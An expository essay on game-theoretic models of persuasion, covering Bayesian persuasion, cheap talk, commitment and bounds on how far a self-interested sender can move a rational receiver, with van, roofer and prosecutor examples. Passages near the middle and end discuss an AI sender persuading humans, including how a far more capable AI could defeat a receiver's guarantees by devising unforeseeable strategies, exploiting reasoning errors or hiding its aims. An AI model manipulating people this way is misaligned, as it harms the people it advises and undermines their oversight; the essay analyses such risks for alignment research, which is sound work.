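# Game-theoretic models of communication with a sender who optimizes persuasion

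## The sender, the receiver and what ignoring a message guarantees

Economists model persuasion as a game between two parties. The sender knows or controls information about some unknown fact and wants to influence a decision. The receiver makes that decision after hearing from the sender, knowing that the sender has an interest in it. Researchers have applied such models to courtrooms, advertising, lobbying, financial disclosure and election campaigns, and lately to AI systems that advise people. The central puzzle, according to Little (2023) in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, is why anyone listens to a speaker with an obvious interest in changing their mind. When the sender is an AI system far more capable than the receiver, another worry is that listening could harm the receiver even if the receiver reasons correctly.

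### The parts of the game

A dealer wants to sell a used van. The van is either sound or faulty, and this condition is the *state*. The dealer knows the state, but the buyer doesn't. The buyer's *prior*, the probability they give to each state before hearing anything, is 0.4 for sound and 0.6 for faulty. The dealer sends a *message*, "sound" or "faulty", and the buyer then takes an *action*, either buying or walking away. Each side has a payoff function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The buyer gets 1 for the right decision (buying a sound van or leaving a faulty one) and 0 for the wrong one. The dealer gets 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, regardless of the state.

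The dealer's *strategy* is the rule that gives, for each state, the chance of each message. Suppose he calls every sound van sound and also calls one faulty van in three sound. Out of 100 vans, 40 are sound and 60 are faulty, so the buyer hears "sound" about 60 vans, of which 40 really are. On hearing "sound", the buyer should therefore raise its probability from 0.4 to 40/60, or about 0.67. On hearing "faulty" it should drop to zero, because this dealer never runs down a sound van. The revised probability is the *posterior*, and the calculation is Bayes' rule:

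Pr(state | message) = Pr(state) × Pr(message | state) ÷ Pr(message)

With these payoffs, the buyer should buy whenever the posterior is at least one half. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego call this cutoff the persuasion threshold in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2021). It rises if buying a bad van is worse than missing a good one.

In an *equilibrium*, neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior. Little requires three things: the sender's message is best in every state, given how the receiver responds; the receiver's action is best given its posterior; and the posterior follows by Bayes' rule from the strategy the sender actually uses. The dealer's rule is not an equilibrium if he can depart from it. When the rule tells him to call a faulty van faulty, he would rather call it sound, because people who hear "sound" buy. The numbers above apply to a dealer who is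 held to his rule, perhaps by a law or an inspector. Economists call the ability to fix a visible, binding rule in advance *commitment*.

### Why listening cannot hurt on average

A buyer who ignores dealers walks away from every van and is right 60 times in 100. This 0.6 is the *prior payoff*, the best expected payoff from acting on the prior alone. A buyer who listens to the dealer above buys 60 vans, of which 40 are sound, and correctly rejects the remaining 40 vans. This buyer is right 80 times in 100.

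The gain follows from a general argument and doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Here p(s) is the prior probability of state s, σ(m|s) is the probability that the sender sends message m in that state, and u(a, s) is the receiver's payoff from action a in state s. The argument has four steps.

1. A receiver who ignores messages settles on one action for every occasion. Call the best such action a₀. The prior payoff is Σₛ p(s) u(a₀, s).
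2. In each state the chances of the various messages add up to one, so the same sum can be split up by message: Σₘ Σₛ p(s) σ(m|s) u(a₀, s). Only the bookkeeping has changed.
3. A receiver who listens may pick a different action after each message. By Bayes' rule, the best action after m is the one that makes Σₛ p(s) σ(m|s) u(a, s) largest. Since a₀ is still on the menu, this maximum is at least as large as the term for m in step 2.
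4. Adding over all messages, the listener expects at least the prior payoff. It expects strictly more if some message that the sender really sends makes another action strictly better than a₀.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this with a government that wants to maximize its citizens' total after-tax income. The government can either impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each State. Picking State by State cannot leave citizens with less in total, because the government could always choose the same regime everywhere.

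Philosophers call the result Good's theorem, after a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to earlier work, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. All three had in mind an observation or an experiment, without an opponent. The proof also applies to messages from a sender because none of its four steps depends on the sender's motives or intelligence, and a strategy the receiver knows is, to the receiver, just an experiment with known odds.

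The guarantee covers what the buyer can expect on average, so an individual buyer can still do worse by listening to the dealer. Of the 100 vans, 20 are faulty ones that the dealer called sound, and their buyers would have been better off ignoring the dealer. Another 40 buyers got a sound van that they would not otherwise have bought.

### What has to be true of the receiver

The receiver must know the sender's strategy. Suppose buyers believe that the dealer calls one faulty van in three sound, when in fact he calls every van sound. They buy all 100 and are right 40 times, whereas they would have been right 60 times if they had ignored him. The theorem still holds given what they believed, since they expected to gain before the conversation, but they were wrong about the dealer. The source can be unreliable. In an example from Ahmed and Salow, a racing tipster's forecasts may be poor, but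 listening still cannot lower the bettor's expected payoff, provided that the bettor has a view of how poor they are. *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out that a sender with commitment shows the receiver the rule, whereas in games without commitment the receiver does not see the rule in advance and it enters through the analysis of equilibrium. A real person would find the second case much more demanding.

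The receiver must also update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. Skyrms adds in *The Value of Knowledge* that the receiver has no reason to value the information unless it is certain beforehand that it will do both.

The guarantee requires a single decision maker whose listening does not change what anyone else does. In games with several players, extra information can hurt the player who has it. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) gives the example of a second mover who does worse by being able to see the first mover's move, because the first mover exploits this. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that such examples compare two different games, one in which the other players know about the extra information and one in which it does not exist. That seems a fair point about the concept, but a receiver whose opponents know about the extra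 information can still be worse off for having it.

Finally, messages must affect payoffs only through the information they carry. Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, calls games with this property "simple". Threats violate this condition, as do messages that take an hour to read and inquiries that change what they investigate. Skyrms illustrates the last case with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

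Even when all of this holds, the guarantee only compares the receiver's payoff with what it would get by ignoring the message. Whitmeyer shows that learning facts before the sender speaks can leave the receiver worse off. With only two possible states, free learning beforehand never lowers the receiver's payoff in its best equilibrium. With three or more states and three or more actions, it sometimes does, even when sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff, because the new facts may leave the receiver with beliefs at which the sender reveals much less. By Good's theorem, early learning cannot lower, on average, the payoff the receiver would get by ignoring the message, but it can reduce what the sender adds to that payoff by more than it raises the payoff itself.

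### Beliefs, actions and welfare

Bayes' rule also limits how the sender can change beliefs, since the receiver's average posterior must equal the prior. In the van example, the buyer's posterior is 2/3 with probability 0.6 and zero with probability 0.4, so the average is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, which is the prior. This holds in general because weighting each posterior for a state by the probability of the message that produces it, then adding over the messages, gives the total probability of that state. Little's more intuitive explanation is that a receiver who expected its belief to go up after the conversation should already have raised it. If one message makes the receiver more confident, another must therefore make it less confident.

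*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calls a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior. It proves that correct updating imposes no other restriction, so a sender who can commit to a suitable rule can produce any such distribution. This gives the sender considerable scope to influence the receiver's actions, because they change abruptly at the threshold rather than in proportion to beliefs.

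A second dealer, also bound to his rule, calls every sound van sound, along with two out of every three faulty ones. The buyer hears "sound" for 80 vans in 100, of which 40 are sound. The posterior is one half, just enough to buy (the models usually let the receiver break a tie in the sender's favor). Sales rise from none to 80 in 100, but the buyer's average belief that a van is sound is still 0.4. The buyer is right 60 times in 100, 40 times by buying and 20 by walking away, which is the same payoff as acting on the prior alone. Persuasion can therefore change what receivers do without changing their average belief or their welfare. Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor who gets a judge to convict 60 percent of defendants when both know that only 30 percent are guilty, has the same structure.

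*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies how much a human receiver gains over the prior payoff when an AI sender persuades optimally. The state is a string of n bits. The human scores a point for each bit guessed correctly, and the AI scores a point for each bit the human guesses to be 1. The AI sees the string and commits to the messaging rule that maximizes its own score. (The second dealer is the one-bit case.) If the bits are independent, the human gains nothing over the prior payoff. If they are correlated, the AI cannot always optimize its persuasion on each bit separately, so the human may gain something, but the total payoff never exceeds 1.5 times the prior payoff. The largest ratio the paper demonstrates is 39/31, or about 1.26, in a six-bit example. The human in this model is guaranteed at least the prior payoff but gains rather little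 from an AI that knows the whole string. These bounds depend on the scoring rule, which counts each bit equally and separately.

### Sorting the models

The main families of models differ in whether the sender can lie and whether it can commit. Fréchette and colleagues vary both in a single game with a sender, a receiver, two states and two actions. The sender may either send any message in any state or, under stricter rules, stay silent but not lie. The researchers vary commitment by changing the probability that the message comes from the rule the sender announced rather than from a secret revision it made after learning the state.

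| | No commitment | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender can lie** | Cheap talk | Bayesian persuasion |
| **Sender can withhold but not lie** | Verifiable disclosure | Same information conveyed as in Bayesian persuasion |

Commitment has opposite effects in the grid's two rows. When senders can lie, more commitment lets more information through, because a binding rule gives their words a meaning that talk alone would lack. When senders can only withhold information, more commitment lets less through, because they can commit to silence that a receiver would otherwise hold against them. Some models that Little covers don't fit the grid, including those where some messages cost the sender more than others and those where senders care about their reputation.

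In the top right cell, "lying" means misreporting which message the rule produced, which the second dealer cannot do. The dealer's rule labels some faulty vans "sound", but the buyer knows the rule and how often this happens.

### Where a superhuman sender would enter

People who speak of superhuman persuasion may mean several things, and they enter the models at different places.

The standard models already allow for a better-informed sender, and often assume that the sender observes the state completely. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest defining the state as whatever the most informative investigation open to the sender would reveal. Modeling a better-informed sender then requires a richer description of the state but no change in the method.

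An AI sender might be better than people at choosing what to reveal. The textbook sender is already superhuman in this respect, because it finds its best strategy without effort or error. If an AI came closer to this ideal than people do, the models would describe it more accurately than they describe people.

A sender might make more credible commitments if, for instance, others can inspect its code or its record across millions of conversations. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with full commitment gains at least as much as it would in any other communication game with the same payoffs and prior. The full-commitment payoff is therefore the most a sender can gain through cleverness of these kinds from a receiver who meets the conditions, and that receiver can expect to do at least as well as it would by acting on its prior.

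A sender might also act directly on how the receiver reasons, by exhausting or flattering the receiver or by exploiting a known error in how people weigh evidence. Standard models can't represent this because they assume the receiver reasons by Bayes' rule. In an example from Skyrms, free evidence has negative value for a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into the prisoner's brain that will make the prisoner update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows.

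These cases are not cleanly separated. If the sender knows more and chooses better, the guarantee still holds only while the receiver knows the sender's strategy. A much more capable sender may devise a strategy that the receiver could not have imagined, let alone assigned a probability to, and so can defeat the guarantee through ability alone, without tampering.

### What a theorem can settle

A theorem about persuasion holds for every sender that fits its assumptions, including ones that nobody has built yet. Tests on existing AI systems are less general. Yachbes and Tardos defend theory on similar grounds, arguing that experiments alone do not yield general guarantees about what a strategic holder of information will reveal, while a model can isolate how incentives affect what information gets through. Only observation can show whether actual people meet the assumptions. According to Little,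 even the most fashionable models, those built on commitment, offer mainly technical insights and don't explain much of what researchers observe in campaigns, partisan media and lobbying.

The theorems are more useful for interpreting evidence. If receivers do worse on average than their prior payoff, at least one of the conditions has failed, and researchers can look for which one. A change in behavior, as in the 80 van sales, does not show that a condition has failed. Neither does a shift in average belief on a single factual question. Bayes plausibility requires the average belief to equal the prior across all the states the receiver thought possible, whereas an experiment on one question holds the state fixed. For example, among buyers shown only sound vans, the first dealer moves the average belief from 0.4 to 0.67, even though every buyer reasons correctly.

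## Cheap talk: messages that cannot be checked

The dealers in the van example could sell to wary buyers because something outside the conversation, such as a law or an inspector, held them to their rules. Without that enforcement, a dealer's words are *cheap talk*. He can say anything without penalty, nothing he says binds him, and the buyer cannot check it before deciding. The buyer can still consider what the dealer would have said if the van had been in a different condition. How much the buyer can learn from the dealer's words depends on the answer, which in turn depends on how far their interests overlap.

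### When talk changes nothing

Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Suppose the buyer ignores whatever the dealer says. The dealer then has no reason to prefer one message to another, so he can call every van sound or choose a message at random. If his message doesn't depend on the van's condition, the buyer's posterior equals the prior, and ignoring him is the best response. This reasoning works for any payoffs, and the receiver gets the payoff from acting on the prior alone.

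In every equilibrium with this dealer, the buyer refuses to buy. The dealer wants a sale whatever the state of the van, so if one message led to a purchase more often than another, he would send it about every van. All the messages he sends must therefore be equally likely to produce a sale. The buyer's posteriors average 0.4, so at least one of these messages leaves him at 0.4 or below, short of the threshold of one half, and he does not buy. He must then refuse after every other message too. Being free to lie hurts the dealer, who sells nothing, whereas the second dealer, who was bound to his rule, sold 80 vans in 100. The buyer does equally well with either dealer.

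*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of MIT course slides on cheap talk, lists this case alongside games in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. By Good's theorem, the receiver in those games gets at least the prior payoff. The sender can hold the receiver to that payoff by sending its usual messages at their usual rates regardless of the state, because the receiver's actions then have no connection with the state. A sender who wants the receiver to do as badly as possible would do this whenever talk left the receiver better off, so the receiver gets exactly the prior payoff. Wolitzky cautions that the two sides' gains and losses must be equal in size, and that ranking the actions in opposite orders is not enough.

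At the other extreme, if both sides rank the actions the same way in every state, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything.

### A sender who wants somewhat more

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed the case where the sender's and receiver's interests are partly aligned. In their best-known example, the state θ is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants its action a to match the state and loses (a − θ)². The sender loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants an action higher than the receiver's ideal by a fixed amount b, the *bias*. For instance, a roofer inspects a roof and advises the homeowner on what share of it to replace. The homeowner wants to replace exactly the share that is rotten, and the roofer wants to replace a little more.

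The roofer cannot credibly state the exact share. If the homeowner believed him, he would add b to the truth. She would expect that and subtract b, so he would add more. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe this spiral in *Comparative Cheap Talk*. Rough categories can still be credible, because moving up a whole category may be too large an exaggeration for a roofer who wants only slightly more work than necessary.

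Suppose cutoffs 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1 divide the states into N intervals, and the roofer reveals only which interval the roof falls in. With squared losses, the homeowner does best to choose the average state in that interval, which is its midpoint. Now take a roof that falls exactly on the cutoff tᵢ. Its roofer must be indifferent between naming the interval below and the interval above. If he strictly preferred the upper one, so would roofers with slightly better roofs, and they would lie. His ideal action, tᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

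tᵢ + b = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Once the roofers at the cutoffs are indifferent, no other roofer has a reason to lie, because the worse the roof, the more work the roofer wants to do.

If the lowest interval has length L, the lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on, and they must add up to one:

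NL + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since L must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be below 1, which limits the number of intervals N. Two intervals require a bias b below 1/4, three require a bias below 1/12, and four require a bias below 1/24. If b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium takes this form, and for a much wider class of payoffs than squared losses. The roofing case illustrates Wolitzky's proof that the number of intervals is finite. For any two actions that the roofer can bring about, there is a state of the roof at which he is indifferent between them, so his ideal action at that state lies halfway between the two. The homeowner takes the lower action only when the roof is no worse than that state, so the lower action is no higher than that state, and the roofer's ideal is at least b above it. The higher action must then be at least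 2b above the lower one, and only finitely many actions that far apart fit between 0 and 1. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

The result depends on the state being continuous. In a version with four possible states a quarter apart, a sender with a bias of 1/8 or less can reveal the state fully, because claiming the next state up would put the receiver's action at least as far above the sender's ideal as the truth would put it below. Wolitzky notes that, for any fixed bias, full honesty eventually stops being an equilibrium as the grid gets finer.

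### The cost of ignoring everything

If b is 0.12, two intervals are possible, because 2 × 0.12 × 2 = 0.48, but three are not, because 2 × 0.12 × 6 = 1.44. The lower interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the upper one 0.74. The roofer in effect says "small job" or "big job", and the homeowner replaces 13 percent of the roof in the first case and 63 percent in the second. When 26 percent of the roof is rotten, the roofer would like to replace 38 percent, which is halfway between 13 and 63, so either message suits the roofer equally well. "Small job" is the more informative message. The roofer is always tempted to exaggerate the damage, so the homeowner can take a low report almost literally, while "big job" covers almost three quarters of all roofs.

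An interval of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to the homeowner's expected loss, because the roof's condition falls in it with probability ℓ and the variance within it is ℓ²/12. If she listens to the roofer, her total expected loss is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. If she ignores him and replaces half of every roof, it is 1/12, or about 0.083. The square roots of these losses give her typical error, which is about 19 percent of the roof if she listens and 29 percent if she doesn't.

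The same calculation for other biases shows what a policy of ignoring every interested party would cost.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Receiver's loss if it listens | Share of the babbling loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

Blanket distrust is therefore expensive with advisers who nearly share the receiver's aims and costs nothing with badly biased ones, whose messages are empty anyway. It also tends to confirm itself. A roofer who expects the homeowner to ignore him has no reason to choose his words with care, so she hears noise and concludes that she was right to ignore him. He loses by this too. With squared losses the sender's expected loss is the receiver's plus b², so his is about 0.050 when she listens and 0.098 when she doesn't. (At a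 bias of 0.12 the homeowner would do better still by letting the roofer decide, if she could bind herself to it.)

The threat of distrust might keep the roofer honest if the two deal with each other repeatedly and the truth comes out after each job. The homeowner could believe him until she catches him lying, then ignore him forever. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, doubt that this threat is credible. Babbling hurts both sides, so both would prefer to call off the punishment when the time came, and a roofer who foresees this has less to fear from lying. They prove that no equilibrium that survives such renegotiation gives the receiver a payoff close to the best it could get if the punishment were certain to be carried out. Compromises can survive. For example, the roofer might tell the truth while the homeowner knowingly replaces a little more of the roof than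 she needs to.

### Which equilibrium to expect

With a bias of 0.12 there are two equilibria, babbling and the one with two intervals. In general, there is at least one equilibrium for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. Crawford and Sobel show that in the uniform example, both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the sender learned the state.

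That is a weak reason to expect it, because the sender knows the state by the time it speaks. A roofer who has found a roof to be 38 percent rotten wants to replace half of it. Under babbling he gets exactly that, whereas "big job" gets him 63 percent and "small job" 13 percent. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, point out that some sender is always in this position. They also explain why the usual methods of discarding implausible equilibria fail here. Those methods restrict what the receiver may infer from a message that no sender is expected to send. With cheap talk, any equilibrium outcome can arise with every message in use, so no such message exists. Joseph Farrell's rival criterion assumes that unused messages are always available and that the receiver must sometimes take them literally. It rules out too much, since in the uniform example it rejects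 every equilibrium whenever there are several.

Chen and colleagues' own test is called *no incentive to separate*. An equilibrium passes if the sender with the lowest possible state would not gain by proving that the state is the lowest. A roofer who finds a perfect roof would like to replace 12 percent of it. Under babbling the homeowner replaces 50 percent, 38 points more than he wants. If he could prove that the roof was perfect, she would replace nothing, only 12 points less than he wants. He would rather prove it, so babbling fails. In the equilibrium with two intervals he says "small job" and she replaces 13 percent, which is almost exactly what he wants, so this equilibrium passes. They prove that under a regularity condition, which the uniform example meets, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. In that example babbling passes once b is at least 1/4, which is also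 when it becomes the only equilibrium.

The reasons for accepting the test vary in strength. One is that a sender who wants to look high should be believed when it admits to being low. If it had even a little hard evidence for such admissions, every equilibrium that fails the test would collapse. Chen and colleagues also add small imperfections to the game. In one version, there is a slight chance that the sender is honest and a slight chance that the receiver is credulous. In another, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. As these imperfections shrink to nothing, the equilibria approach ones that pass the test. But the proofs cover only equilibria in which senders with higher states make higher claims. Without such a restriction, every equilibrium survives the small chance of honesty and credulity, at least in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions. Theorists thus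 have a decent case for studying the most informative equilibrium, as most do, but a homeowner meeting a roofer for the first time has less assurance that he is playing it.

### Senders who want the same thing in every state

The roofer's words carry some credibility because his ideal rises with the state. But many persuaders want the same outcome in every state. A salesperson on commission, for example, wants a sale whatever the product is worth. When there is a single product to buy or leave, as with the van, the salesperson's talk has no effect. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that talk can influence the buyer when the sender knows about more than one thing.

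In the simplest example, a seller has two products. The value of each to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of keeping the money, which only the buyer knows. The seller wants to sell one of the products and doesn't mind which. If the seller says nothing, each product is worth 1/2 on average, and the buyer buys half the time. If the seller says which product is better, that product is worth 2/3 on average, and the buyer buys two-thirds of the time. The seller gains nothing by naming the worse product, because naming either one brings the same chance of a sale. The buyer's expected value also rises, from 0.625 to about 0.722.

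The result holds even without the symmetry between the products that makes this example easy. Suppose the sender reports only which side of some line the truth lies on, in a space with at least two dimensions. If the line is rotated half a turn around a point, the two messages trade places, so any advantage one had for the sender at the start belongs to the other at the end. The advantage changes smoothly during the rotation, so at some angle it is zero and the sender has no reason to lie. The argument works for any smoothly varying aims, even lopsided ones, as long as the receiver knows them. Chakraborty and Harbaugh imagine a news network that gains four times as much from playing up one political scandal as from playing up another. Viewers raise their estimate of the more profitable scandal only slightly when the network plays it up, but raise their estimate of the other a lot when the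 network plays that one up, so the network gains equally from either message.

This kind of talk benefits a single receiver. It helps the sender only if the sender prefers one high estimate and one low one to two middling ones. With several receivers, the benefit to them can disappear. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's jury example, conviction requires a unanimous vote, and a defense lawyer chooses whether to stress the client's innocence or good character. Each argument persuades some jurors. In some cases every juror is worse off on average than if the lawyer had said nothing, because jurors who favor conviction lose when others switch to acquittal.

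Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found exactly how much a sender with fixed aims can gain. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker, who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75 percent sure that it is the good one, and so does nothing without advice. The think tank gets 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 otherwise.

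If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2, so full honesty would not last. Making that recommendation less trustworthy solves the problem. Suppose the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A lawmaker who hears "2" is then 75 percent sure that reform 2 is good, and so is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. If the lawmaker passes it half the time, recommending reform 2 gives the think tank an average payoff of 1. Recommending reform 1 also gives it 1, because the think tank recommends reform 1 only when it is good and the lawmaker therefore always passes it. The think tank gains nothing by departing from this strategy, and it gets 1 instead of nothing. In Wolitzky's version of the example, the lawmaker gets 1/3 for passing a good reform and loses 1 for passing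 a bad one. The lawmaker's expected payoff rises from 0 to 1/9, a third of what full honesty would bring.

The general rule looks at the sender's least favorite message. Let v(μ) be the most the sender can get when the receiver's belief is μ. The most it can gain from cheap talk is then

max over Bayes-plausible sets of posteriors of [the lowest v(μ) in the set]

A sender can always weaken a message that is too favorable to it, as the think tank does with "2", but it cannot make up for one that is too unfavorable. The think tank cannot get more than 1, because no way of giving advice raises the lawmaker's confidence in reform 2 after every message. With commitment, the sender would get the average of v(μ) instead of the lowest value, so the think tank would get 5/3.

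These equilibria are more fragile than the roofer's. The think tank is indifferent between its two messages, yet the lawmaker relies on it to choose between them according to the facts. Wolitzky doubts that it would, since even a slight private reason to prefer one message would probably determine which one it sends. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 result by Diehl and Kuzmics that confirms this worry for games like the seller's. They showed that no informative equilibrium is robust if the receiver is even slightly unsure of the sender's aims. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had found that talk can still be informative under some doubt, for instance when the sender's aims are one of a short list and the sender knows about more dimensions than the list has entries. The two findings seem compatible, since a short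 list of possible aims is a milder kind of doubt than a continuous range of them.

Steg and colleagues suppose instead that the receiver knows the sender's aims and that those aims depend slightly on the state. With two states, the sender's best payoff then survives, but only for some small changes in its aims. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) considers a receiver with a little information of its own. According to Steg and colleagues, the sender's best equilibrium survives in this case if the sender sometimes reveals a state completely, as the think tank does when it says "1".

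### Why eloquence has no role

These results don't depend on how well the sender speaks. In the roofing case, how much information gets through depends on the prior and on b. Wolitzky shows that wording doesn't matter because each message can be replaced by the action it leads to without changing the equilibrium. The receiver learns from a message only that the state is one in which the sender would choose to send it.

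A far more capable roofer with the same bias and the same homeowner could convey no more than an ordinary one. Suppose a roofer with a bias of 0.12 discovers a speech so moving that any homeowner who hears it replaces 80 percent of the roof. Every roofer who would rather have 80 percent replaced than 63 would give the speech, and those are the roofers whose customers' roofs are more than about 60 percent rotten. Homeowners who know this would expect a roof about 80 percent rotten, so replacing 80 percent would seem right to them. But roofers who find between 26 and 60 percent rot would still say "big job", which homeowners would now take to mean about 43 percent, and some of those roofers would switch to the speech to avoid that. Homeowners would then revise what they infer from each message, and no equilibrium with three intervals exists, because that requires a bias below 1/12.

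Real persuaders exaggerate, but pure cheap-talk models cannot capture this because their messages have no meaning apart from their use. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives messages a literal meaning and lowers the sender's payoff more for bigger lies. Almost every sender then overstates the state. The receiver expects this and discounts the message accordingly, so the receiver is not systematically deceived. A sender who told the truth would do worse, because the receiver would discount that message too. Senders with low states reveal them, while those with high states cluster at the top of the message scale. Kartik links this to experiments in which people reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts.

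All this assumes that the receiver knows the sender's aims. In the model of Chen and colleagues, everything except the state is common knowledge, including the bias. A homeowner who overestimates the bias throws away useful advice. Underestimating it is harmless up to a point. Suppose she takes the bias to be 0.12 and responds to "small job" and "big job" by replacing 13 and 63 percent of the roof, when the bias is really 0.2. The roofer says "big job" somewhat too often, and her loss is about 0.048, still well below the 0.083 from ignoring him. If the bias is really 0.4, he calls every roof a big job and she replaces 63 percent of each one. A sender this biased therefore gains by hiding its aims, and the homeowner's loss rises to about 0.100, more than if she had ignored him.

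## A sender who commits to how information is produced

The roofer chooses his words after seeing the roof, so the homeowner discounts them. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender instead commits to a rule for producing information before learning the state, as the second van dealer did. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the model with the example of a prosecutor who tries to persuade a judge.

### The prosecutor's investigation

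A prosecutor and a judge both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The law requires him to report the full result truthfully, but he can choose an investigation that is more or less likely to incriminate innocent people.

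Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 times in 100. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and makes no mistakes. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60 people, 30 of them guilty and 30 innocent, so an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability exactly 0.5 and the judge convicts. The investigation clears the other 40 defendants, all of them innocent. The judge therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

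The prosecutor cannot improve on this. If his investigation cleared some guilty people, he could redesign it to incriminate them, which would add convictions and make an incriminating result more convincing. If an incriminating result left the judge 60 percent sure of guilt, he could let the investigation incriminate a few more innocent people, and the judge would still convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove versions of both points for general payoffs. The receiver takes the action the sender likes least only when certain that it is right. When the receiver takes any other action while in doubt about the state, it is typically indifferent between two actions.

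The 60 percent figure assumes that an undecided judge convicts. This assumption barely matters, because the prosecutor could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people, so that the judge's belief in guilt is just above one half when she convicts, and still get almost 60 percent. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that the way the receiver breaks ties does not affect the sender's equilibrium payoff in almost all models with finitely many states and actions. It also gives an exception, in which the judge is indifferent between sentencing a defendant to life imprisonment and to death, while the prosecutor prefers an acquittal to an execution. Evidence about guilt cannot break that tie, so if the judge would choose death, the prosecutor does best to reveal nothing.

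### Who bears the errors

The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100 with or without the prosecutor's investigation, so it doesn't change her expected payoff. But with the investigation, she convicts 30 innocent defendants instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones. An innocent defendant's chance of conviction rises from zero to three in seven.

The judge doesn't mind because she counts the two kinds of error equally. If she thought convicting an innocent person was nine times as bad as freeing a guilty one, she would convict only when at least 90 percent sure. The prosecutor could then get about 33 convictions, of which about three would be of innocent people. She would still gain nothing from the investigation, since convicting 3.3 innocent people would be as bad to her as freeing 30 guilty ones.

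The guarantee from Good's theorem covers the receiver's payoff, and covers other people only as far as that payoff takes them into account. Doval and Smolin (2021), in *Persuasion and Welfare*, study how scores, ratings and recommendations affect the members of a population. They characterize which combinations of individual payoffs an information policy can produce, and when a policy can benefit some people without hurting anyone. Credit ratings are one of their applications. A lender who follows a rating could do as well as before while the mistakes fall on different applicants.

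### A ceiling on persuasion

The prosecutor's 60 percent is also the most any sender could achieve with this judge. Let p be the prior probability that the state is favorable, meaning the receiver would want to take the action the sender is after. Let t be the persuasion threshold, with p below t, and let A be the overall probability that the receiver acts.

1. The receiver acts only when its posterior is at least t. The state is therefore favorable on at least a share t of the occasions when it acts, so Pr(favorable and acts) ≥ t × A.
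2. The state is favorable with probability p in total, so Pr(favorable and acts) ≤ p.
3. Putting these together, t × A ≤ p, and therefore A ≤ p/t.

Yachbes and Tardos prove this for a threshold of one half, as a step in their analysis of AI advice. The argument holds for any level of sender intelligence, any number of messages and any length of conversation, with or without commitment. It requires only that the receiver's posteriors are correct given the sender's actual strategy, and that the receiver never acts when its posterior is below the threshold. A sender with commitment can reach the ceiling by always recommending the action when the state is favorable and recommending it with probability p(1 − t)/(t(1 − p)) when the state is unfavorable. For the prosecutor, this probability is 3/7.

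| Prior | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.10 | 20% | 13% | 11% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 40% | 32% |

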